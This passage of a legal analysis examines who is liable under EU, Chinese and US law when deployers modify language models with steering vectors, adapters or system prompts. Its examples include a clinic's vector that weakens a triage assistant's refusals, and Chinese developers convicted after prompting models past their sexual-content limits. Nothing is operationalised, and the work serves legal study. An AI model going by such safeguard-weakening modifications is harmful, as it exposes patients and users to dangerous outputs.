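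There are good arguments the other way. Unlike a newspaper, which prints what an author wrote, the assistant produces its answer by running, and Recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive also covers products whose output is information. Its examples include a health monitoring service, traffic data for a navigation system, and a smoke alarm, which it treats as defective if the alarm fails to warn. A triage assistant that fails to send a patient with chest pain to a nurse is much like a broken alarm. Wagner himself concedes that the court's reasoning is weaker now that the directive covers some services, because that reasoning depended on separating products from services.

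The case for liability seems stronger for a tool that a company offers for medical triage than for a general chatbot that receives a medical question. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The rest of the analysis assumes that the patient would win on it.

### How a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Article 8(2) of the directive treats anyone as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available or put it into service. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is substantial if it was unforeseen and affects the system's compliance or purpose. If safety law sets no threshold, the directive applies much the same test as the Blue Guide. The change must be unforeseen, alter the product's performance, purpose or type, and either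 change the hazard or raise the risk.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a court dealing with a vector installed before then may need this fallback. Under Recital 39 of the directive, a change of function, an effect on compliance or a change of risk would each be enough on its own. However, the article requires both parts of the test, and it prevails over the recital.

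The clinics' vector changes the assistant's performance by making it refuse less often, and the studies of jailbreaks suggest that it also raises risk. It is less clear whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. If the vendor of a licensed triage product had assessed steering against refusals, the change might not be substantial, and the clinics would not become a manufacturer by making it. A careful risk assessment by the vendor could therefore protect customers who steer the product.

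A defence specific to modifiers lets them escape liability if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works well for a company that fits new brakes to a machine if the control panel later catches fire. A vector added at layer 40 of 80 alters the activations in every later layer, so the modifier would struggle to identify any part of the model's answers that it did not affect. The modifier's best evidence would come from rerunning the patient's question from the saved configuration with the vector off. If the model gave the same dangerous answer, the modifier could argue that the vector had not affected whatever was wrong. A court would still have to accept that a behaviour is a "part" of the product, which the directive's wording does not obviously support.

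### What manufacturer's control means

Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the manufacturer's control, and Article 4(5) defines control broadly:

(the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to the change) OR (it can supply software updates)

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The original manufacturer's control over a change therefore determines both whether a customer who makes the change becomes a manufacturer and whether the original manufacturer stays liable for the result.

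A company that hosts a model can always update it. If the second half of the definition is read literally, any change a customer made to that model would therefore be within the host's control, even one the host had forbidden. The customer would then never become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the host might be liable for a change it had tried to prevent.

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), avoids half of this problem by making a modifier a manufacturer if it acted without the original manufacturer's consent, regardless of who can send updates. But the bill keeps the wider definition of control for the original manufacturer's own defences. On its literal wording, a German court could hold a host liable alongside a customer who had steered the model without permission. Asking whether the manufacturer controlled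 the modification itself would fit the directive better, and a court could read the German rule that way.

The developer has limited ability to supply updates for downloaded weights, because it can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on the clinics' servers. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for the lack of a security update that it supplied but the owner failed to install.

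### Whether a steering interface counts as consent

Suppose a developer hosts its model and lets customers send their own steering vectors or adapters. The clinics install their vector this way, and the developer never examines it.

The developer would rely on Recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component "merely by providing for the technical possibility", by recommending certain brands or by failing to prohibit the component. A steering vector is arguably such a component, and the interface provides the technical possibility of integrating it. The developer could add that nobody can consent to a change without knowing what it is. Customers might send thousands of vectors a day, and a developer liable for all of them would probably close the interface.

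The patient has several replies. Recital 18 narrows what counts as consent to integration or inter-connection, but it sets no matching limit on consent to modifying a product, which Article 4(5) covers separately. Besides making integration possible, the developer wrote instructions for the interface, charges for its use and adds the vector to the activations on its own machines. The patient could argue from that last fact that the developer "performs" the integration, in which case she would not need to prove consent. In Recital 50's example, a television is sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company, and the television's maker remains liable for the app. A developer that advertises steering as a feature of its model is in a similar position.

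How much the developer does should decide most cases:

| What the developer does | Does it consent to the clinics' change? |
|---|---|
| Publishes weights without mentioning steering | No |
| Publishes weights with a guide to steering | Probably not, since a guide adds little to the technical possibility |
| Runs any vector that customers send | Disputed, but probably yes for the kinds of change it invites |
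| Tests each adapter before allowing it | Yes |
| Offers its own vectors at listed strengths | Yes, and it also makes the component |

The third row is the hardest case. The terms of use might forbid vectors that weaken safeguards, and the developer could then deny that it had consented to the clinics' vector. That argument would be convincing if the clinics had set out to remove the safeguards, but it is less so if the developer invites customers to reduce needless refusals and forbids only the side effects, because the developer would be accepting the benefits of a change but not its known risks.

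This rule discourages developers from testing adapters, because a developer that tests them takes on more liability than one that publishes its weights and never looks at what customers do with them. A vendor that let the clinics choose from a list of tested steering strengths would clearly be authorising the change. It could reasonably charge for accepting that liability, and its tests should reduce the number of claims. Even so, some vendors will prefer to forbid every modification and hope that customers comply.

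### Changes for the deployer's own service

A deployer may object that it has never supplied a product to anyone. The clinics run the assistant on their own servers, and no patient receives a copy.

The objection is weak when patients use the assistant themselves, because making a product available includes any supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and the directive covers software that people reach through a network. If only nurses use the assistant, it is not supplied to patients, but putting a product into service is an alternative to making it available. A product is put into service when it is first used in business and nobody has placed it on the market before. The definition of a manufacturer also includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

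A licensed triage product that only nurses use is a harder case. The vendor has already placed it on the market, so the clinics could argue that their use of the steered version was not a first use. But under the preamble, a substantially modified product is new and enters service when its software is modified. The legislators probably intended this, though the article itself is less explicit.

Two older judgments of the Court of Justice help to distinguish using a product from making one. In a 2001 Danish case, a hospital pharmacy had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and the fluid ruined one. The Court held that strict liability applied even though the fluid had never left the public hospital system. In a 2011 French case, a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery. Because the hospital had only used the mattress, its liability fell under national law rather than the directive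 then in force. A clinic that runs a vendor's assistant unchanged resembles the French hospital, but if it installs a vector that substantially modifies the assistant, it looks much more like the Danish one.

### Open-source models and tools

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university laboratory posts a steering vector for anyone to use, a patient generally cannot sue the laboratory under these rules. But a clinic that builds the vector into its assistant can be liable for the vector's defects.

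Publishing weights for free does not guarantee this protection. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is open and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on. Many open-weight licences restrict some uses, and weights are not source code in the ordinary sense. The supply must also be non-commercial, and the directive can treat a free product as commercial, for example when a company supplies it as part of a sponsoring campaign. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting would struggle to show that it had no business purpose. A non-profit has a better chance of qualifying, because the preamble treats its free software as non-commercial in principle.

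### The clinic case in four versions

Suppose the clinics built the assistant themselves around a commercial developer's model, and everything reached the market after 8 December 2026. In the hosted versions, the developer runs any vector customers send. Either the vector causes the harm, and the unsteered model would have told the patient to see a doctor, or a flaw in the base model causes it, and the model gives the same wrong answer with the vector off.

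| Version | Whom the patient can sue | Best remaining defences |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, harm from the vector | The clinics. A claim against the developer would probably fail | Developer: the defect arose after release. Clinics: almost none |
| Downloaded weights, flaw in the base model | The clinics and the developer | Both: nobody could have discovered the flaw. Developer: the assistant's design caused the defect |
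| Hosted interface, harm from the vector | The clinics, and the developer if it controlled the change | Developer: it did not consent, or it followed the clinics' instructions. Clinics: almost none |
| Hosted interface, flaw in the base model | The clinics and the developer | Both: nobody could have discovered the flaw |

The clinics appear in every row because they made the assistant. A claimant can sue them as manufacturers without relying on Article 8(2), so they cannot use the modifier's defence that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components it built in, so the clinics are liable for the developer's flaw. They could still dispute that the assistant's answer was unsafe or that it caused the kidney damage.

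**Downloaded weights, harm caused by the steering vector.** The developer supplied a component, the base model, and can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the weights. The patient might reply that a model whose safeguards fail under a little steering was defective from the start, since the developer could foresee that people would steer it. A court would probably hesitate to accept this argument, because it could make most open-weight models defective. Even random steering weakened the refusals of the models that Korznikov and colleagues tested. The clinics could argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, but courts judge that defence against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and researchers have published studies of this side effect.

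**Downloaded weights, flaw in the base model.** The patient can sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the clinics gave the developer. It might argue that it never offered the model for medical use and that the clinics should have added a drug-interaction check. This argument would carry some weight if the model performed as well as people could expect from a general model, and much less if it confused two common drugs. If the developer falls within the open-source exclusion, the patient can sue only the clinics.

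Consent matters most when the developer hosts the interface and the vector causes the harm. If the developer controlled the change, it can no longer argue that the defect arose after release. It can still use the component maker's defence, which suits these facts well because the clinics supplied the vector and set how strongly the developer's servers applied it. The patient would have to show that the defect also lay in the developer's own service, for example because it accepted strengths known to stop the model from refusing requests. The developer's consent would not release the clinics from liability, because they still made the assistant.

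When a model is offered through a hosted interface and the flaw is in the base model, the host is least able to defend itself. It remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, and courts judge the model's safety as of the time it leaves the host's control, which may never happen while the service runs. The defence based on scientific knowledge uses the same cutoff. If researchers discovered the flaw in March and a patient was hurt in June, the host could not rely on what was known when it launched the model in January.

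When both companies are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from either. If a court awards her €200,000 and she recovers it all from the clinics, they can claim a share from the developer under national law. The German bill divides the cost mainly by how far each company caused the harm, so a developer responsible for three-quarters of the harm would owe the clinics €150,000. A contract between the companies can change this division but cannot limit what the patient receives. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

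Someone else's misconduct does not reduce her claim either. If an attacker used a jailbreak to plant a dangerous answer in her conversation and the assistant was defective, the clinics would still owe her the full amount. Her own fault might reduce that amount, for instance if she had used a jailbreak to get past a warning.

### Disclosure and presumed defects

The patient knows only what the assistant told her. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For the clinics, this could include the vector, the request log and the results of failed tests. The court can protect trade secrets and require the clinics to present technical records in a form she can understand.

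The directive also provides presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what she has to prove is likely.

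The last presumption could decide many AI cases. The patient would not have to explain how activation steering works or why it makes her case hard to prove. She might show that the assistant began to approve painkillers more readily in the week the clinics installed the vector, and ask the court to presume what she could not prove. The clinics could respond by rerunning her question with the vector off, but this would help them only against a claim that the vector caused the harm.

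Records therefore expose careless deployers as well as helping honest ones. A deployer that keeps no optional records has none to disclose, which might tempt some to keep few. The directive counters this only where the law requires logs. Under Recital 46, a product that lacks a legally required logging function counts as breaking safety rules, so the court presumes it defective. This will matter for high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's logging duties apply.

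Wagner says the directive treats breaches of safety rules inconsistently. Under one article, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under another, a breach only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the manufacturer can rebut. If the clinics skipped a mandatory reassessment after adding their vector, which article applied could determine whether they were allowed to prove that the assistant was safe anyway. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to resolve the inconsistency.

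The duty to disclose applies only to the parties to the case, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. With a hosted model, if the patient sues only the clinics, she may be unable to obtain the developer's logs, so she has a reason to sue the developer as well from the start.

The injured person has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so the clinics should keep the full record of each configuration for at least ten years after last using it.

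### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. The directive sets no ceiling on compensation, and claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves.

The directive does not cover many of the harms that a modified model can cause. A privacy infringement does not create liability by itself, for example when the clinics' adapter reveals a patient's notes to a stranger. Neither does discrimination, such as when the steered assistant gives worse advice to patients who write in Polish but nobody is injured. Purely financial loss, such as the fee for an unnecessary private appointment, is also excluded. People harmed in these ways have to use data protection law, discrimination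 law or national liability rules.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those claims easier. The directive would have kept national fault-based rules but given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Wagner approves of the decision to abandon it and considers ordinary liability law the right way to protect personal rights against AI.

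After the withdrawal, 27 sets of national rules determine who must prove carelessness and what a company must disclose in claims outside product liability. If Wagner is right that a chatbot's advice is not a product, those rules will also govern the claim of the patient with damaged kidneys. She would have to show that the clinics chose or tested the vector carelessly, perhaps without any right to see the test results first.

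## Liability for fault and misuse in China and the United States

Where strict product liability does not apply, the injured person has to prove fault, which in civil cases usually means negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused the damage. Criminal courts normally require more, often proof that the defendant acted knowingly or on purpose.

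American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. In its modern form, a person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of an accident, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose that fully testing the clinics' steering vector costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million injury from 5% to 1%. The tests prevent 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 of expected harm, so the clinics would be negligent to skip them.

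A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk beforehand, even without predicting the exact accident. Published research makes it harder for a deployer to argue that steering's effect on jailbreaks was unforeseeable.

Contributory liability makes a person legally responsible for helping someone else do wrong, usually only if the helper knew or should have known about the wrongdoing. It matters most to companies that host other people's adapters.

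### The AlienChat convictions

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that two developers built in 2023 on language models from abroad. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court found that they had overridden the model's limits on sexual content by writing and revising system prompts, which change a model's behavior at runtime through text alone.

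Police had arrested the developers in April 2024, after a user complained. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.6 million yuan in fees, according to the Yangtse Evening Post report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene.

On appeal, the defence disputed what had caused those replies. One developer's lawyer said his client had edited the prompt to make the chatbot more intelligent and more responsive to users' emotions. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* reports that he also argued that the foreign models were prone to sexual replies at the time and that users had steered the conversations towards sex. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography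 Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, the lawyer asked for expert witnesses and for experiments to check whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content.

A useful experiment would send the same user messages to the same model with and without the developers' prompt. If p₁ is the share of obscene replies with the prompt and p₀ the share without it, the prompt accounts for

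(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of them. Taking the 29% from the sample and an invented 10% without the prompt, the answer is about 66%. The test needs the model as it was in 2023, though, and only the foreign companies that hosted it could have kept that version available.

Even a result like that might not have helped the defendants much. Two-thirds of 3,618 segments is still about 2,400 in the sample alone, and the first court had said the quantity of material was far above the threshold for a crime. It had also treated the wording of the prompts as evidence of intent.

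The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave the final judgment on 3 December 2026. It left both sentences unchanged but changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* obscene material, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). Early press accounts report the verdict but not the court's answer on causation.

The name of the offence had been in dispute since the investigation began. Prosecutors charged the developers with dissemination, but the trial court substituted production. It accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination but thought that the developers had played a decisive role in creating the content. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers only supply a tool and at most help users produce pornography. He questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users. His objection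 would be stronger if the developers had supplied the model unchanged. Writing instructions that apply to every conversation is more than supplying a tool, although the users' part could still be a reason for a lighter sentence.

### The Zhejiang convictions

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reached a similar result in 2026, and its reasoning is better documented. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in Legal Daily (法治日报), describes six defendants led by a former AI programmer at a large games company. They changed a base model to produce sexual text and images, and sold access through a foreign platform from January 2025.

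The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but earned only about $24,000. Examiners classed over 9,000 of 12,500 randomly sampled still images as obscene, along with over 5,000 of the animations. The court imposed fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. In its view, the defendants had substantial control over the output, so their conduct was a direct cause of it. The court also relied on the fact that the base model had its own safety limits and so was not a criminal tool until the defendants made it one.

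A civil court could apply the same reasoning about control to the clinics, because they choose the prompt, the vector and its strength, even though a patient types the question. The clinics might be negligent, but their plan does not resemble a crime because, unlike the defendants in Yuyao, they want safe answers to medication questions.

The judge who handled the case, Zhu Zhanglin, also warned against basing sentences on simple counts of output, because an AI system can quickly produce thousands of images. She would distinguish bulk generation from generation on request, and public distribution from closed conversations. Her approach seems right for runtime modifications in general, because one small file can affect every answer a service gives, so the number of answers is a better measure of the service's popularity than of the modifier's guilt.

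### Adapters that users trained

CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* identifies the defendant in the Ultraman case as Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, which ran a website for generating images. Users of the site, rather than the company, trained the infringing LoRA adapters by uploading pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and using the site's tools. Other users could then load an adapter and generate new pictures of the character. A company that held rights in Ultraman sued for 300,000 yuan.

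In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement. It found no evidence that the platform had supplied the infringing works jointly with users, and it accepted that the platform had no general duty to check uploads in advance. But the platform should have known what was happening, for reasons that China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) sets out:

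- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage and on the adapters' own covers.
- The platform adapted open-source models for its customers, charged membership fees and rewarded users who published adapters.
- An Ultraman adapter reproduces the character reliably, so the platform could foresee what it would be used for.

The platform had also failed to act. It stated in its user agreement that it would not review what users uploaded, and according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the evidence did not clearly show a complaint channel in an obvious place. After the claimant sued, the platform blocked the material and began checking for infringement, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier. The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and adapters and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. An appeal court upheld the judgment that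 December.

The court's reasoning about reliable output matters well beyond copyright. The court thought that the results of generative AI were generally too random for a platform to identify in advance, and that the adapter removed much of this randomness. On that reasoning, a host will find it harder to deny having foreseen what a modification does if the modification works reliably. Side effects are harder to foresee. A host can tell from the label "Ultraman" what an adapter will produce, but nothing about an adapter trained on clinic notes suggests that it might weaken refusals, so a host without complaints or test results would have a good defence.

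Two other Chinese cases help to show where the line falls.

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, February 2024 | A company's own service generated Ultraman pictures on request | Company directly liable, 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou, 2024 | Users trained adapters, and the platform promoted them and did not check | Platform liable for contributing, 30,000 yuan |
| Shanghai, November 2025 | A user trained and published an adapter of the cartoon character Medusa | User liable, 50,000 yuan. Platform not liable |

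The Shanghai platform avoided liability because it had warned users, set up complaint and review procedures, promptly removed the infringing adapters and updated its screening, according to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Intellectual Property 2026* that Chinese courts hold platforms liable for contributing to infringement only if they knew or should have known of it and did not respond effectively. This approach rewards hosts that look for infringement, whereas a developer that tests customers' adapters may take on more liability under the EU's product liability rules.

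The Chinese law professor 熊 argues in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025) that when particular prompts reliably reproduce infringing content, the measures a hosting platform must take can include changing the model's parameters.

### The modification defence in American product law

American courts have long handled cases in which a buyer altered a machine before it injured someone. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". A manufacturer can therefore defend itself by showing that someone substantially modified the product after the sale and that the modification caused the injury.

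The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, decided in 1980. A company owned a plastic-moulding machine that would run only with its safety gate closed. The gate got in the way of moulding beads onto a long cord, so the company cut a hole in it. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and into the machine. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the gate made this work impossible, and the jury found it 40% responsible for the accident. New York's highest court still ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer is not liable when a buyer destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

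Many other states make an exception for foreseeable changes. An Arizona statute limits the defence to modifications that were not reasonably foreseeable. New Jersey's highest court took a similar position in *Soler v. Castmaster* in 1984. The reasoning is that a manufacturer who can predict that customers will remove a guard can often design a better one.

New York has softened its rule in two ways that bear on language models. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because the manufacturer might have designed it to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had taken the guard off a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even when the modification defence defeats a claim about the design.

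The clinics' steering vector resembles the hole in the gate because it leaves most refusals in place but lets some dangerous requests through. If the vector hurt a patient in New York, the developer of the downloaded model could rely on *Robinson* against a claim that the model's design was defective. In Arizona, a jury would consider whether the developer could have foreseen the vector. A developer that hosted the model and sold a refusal setting as a feature would be closer to the forklift maker. Any developer that knew steering weakened jailbreak resistance and didn't disclose it could face a failure-to-warn claim under *Liriano*.

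All of this assumes that a model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning. If a court elsewhere disagreed, the injured patient would be left with a negligence claim.

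### Federal bills and state laws

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle that question by treating AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a system. A deployer would be liable as though it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers that publish technical details from many claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools. Neither bill appears to have become law.

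States have gone further. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The clinics could not use the autonomy defense, but they could argue that their vector did not affect an answer.

Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) reports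 that the US Department of Justice intervened to support the challenge to the original law, which a presidential order had singled out as excessive.

The new law defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as

a deliberate change → a material change in the system's use

where "use" means the intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company that makes such a change, and thereby turns a system into one the law covers, becomes a developer. If an unrelated company changes the use of a system that is already covered, the earlier developer stops counting as one. The original 2024 law had instead looked for any new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. It would also have required deployers to complete an impact assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification, a duty that still appeared in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*,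 which merely postponed the law.

The new definition covers far fewer runtime modifications than the original. Suppose the clinics' assistant decides which patients get an urgent appointment, and a new vector makes it rank Polish speakers lower. The original definition would probably have counted the vector as a substantial modification. The new one does not, because the assistant is still doing triage. If the clinics had licensed the product, its vendor would remain the developer, even though the vendor had nothing to do with the vector.

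The law requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, including changes to parameters or default settings that are likely to affect a system's performance. Deployers must keep records of their compliance for three years, which may include version identifiers and changelogs. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that, in discrimination lawsuits, the law divides liability by relative fault and holds a developer liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. These provisions would not help the patient whose kidneys failed after bad advice, because her claim is not about discrimination. She would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

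### Who should bear the loss

The simplest rule would place liability on whoever made the change, since the modifier chose it and knows what it was for. The rule is also easy to apply when good records exist, and it protects developers who publish models for others to build on. The Chinese criminal cases follow it, and *Robinson* comes close. But the rule gives developers no reason to make safeguards that survive small changes, or to tell deployers what they know about the risks.

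Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For some risks, that is clearly the developer. If 1,000 deployers each spent $5,000 discovering that steering weakens a model's refusals, they would spend $5 million in total, while the developer might establish it once for $200,000 and publish the result. But the developer cannot cheaply test whether the clinics' assistant recognises a heart attack from the way their patients describe one. Who should bear the cost under Calabresi's approach therefore depends on the risk, and disputes over which risk caused an injury could take years.

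The third possibility is to hold both liable, each for failing to take the precautions it should have taken. The cost of this approach depends on whether each pays only its own share or the patient can collect the full damages from either one.

This matters a lot when the deployer has little money. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the clinics 70% at fault and the developer 30%, but the clinics have only $100,000 and no insurance.

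| Rule | Clinics pay | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the modifier is liable | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Only the cheapest avoider is liable, and that is the developer | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Each pays its own share | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Either can owe the whole sum | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

Having few assets also weakens a clinic's incentive to be careful. The clinics' $30,000 of tests would prevent $40,000 of expected harm, but the clinics can lose at most $100,000. The tests therefore save them only 0.04 × $100,000 = $4,000 in expected liability, so a clinic concerned only with money would skip them. Making the developer pay the difference compensates the patient but doesn't change this calculation. Compulsory insurance would do more, because an insurer that had to cover the full $1 million could charge much higher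 premiums to clinics that did not test.

A better test for liability than foreseeability alone is whether the developer could have taken a reasonable precaution that would probably have prevented the injury. That could be a published warning or, on a hosted model, a limit on steering strength. If developers were liable whenever they could foresee that somebody would weaken a model's refusals, they would have to answer for every altered copy, and many would stop publishing weights. But ignoring foreseeability would allow a developer to invite customers to turn refusals down, knowing that this made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, and leave the injured patients to seek compensation from a bankrupt clinic.

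Holding developers and deployers each liable according to their fault seems the best starting point, with insurance for deployers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Making either party liable for the full damages is easiest to justify when the developer invited the type of change that caused the harm. It is harsh on a developer who only released a model and gave a fair warning. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Colorado moved in developers' favour when it replaced joint and several liability with comparative fault, and people injured by deployers who cannot pay will bear those deployers' share of the loss.

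### Contracts that shift the cost

Companies can shift these costs among themselves, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer might require the clinics to indemnify it against any claim arising from their steering vector, or a vendor might indemnify the clinics as long as they leave its product unmodified. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers against copyright claims over AI output, but only if they used the guardrails and filters built into its products. A deployer that steers a model should therefore check whether doing so forfeits its protection.

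Such terms can shift the risk to the company with better information or cheaper insurance, and an indemnity tied to tested settings gives a deployer a reason to stay within those settings. But small deployers rarely get to negotiate with large developers, so the risk may instead go to whichever company has less bargaining power.

As in the EU, a contract between two companies does not limit what an injured patient can claim from either of them. Similarly, the Hangzhou platform's user agreement did not protect it against the owner of the Ultraman rights, and the court counted the platform's refusal to review uploads against it. An indemnity is worth no more than the assets or insurance behind it. In the example above, if the developer had paid the patient $900,000, it would recover nothing even with a full indemnity from the clinics, because they have already spent everything they had.

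Some of these terms are also unenforceable. Colorado's new statute voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own part in discriminatory decisions, and the AI LEAD Act would restrict contracts that unreasonably limit developers' liability to deployers. An indemnity would not have spared the AlienChat developers their prison sentences, because a contract cannot transfer a prison sentence to another party.

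The clinics also cannot safely rely on a waiver that patients accept before using the assistant. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign away the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission. California's highest court refused to enforce the waiver because people who need medical care lack the power to bargain over the terms.
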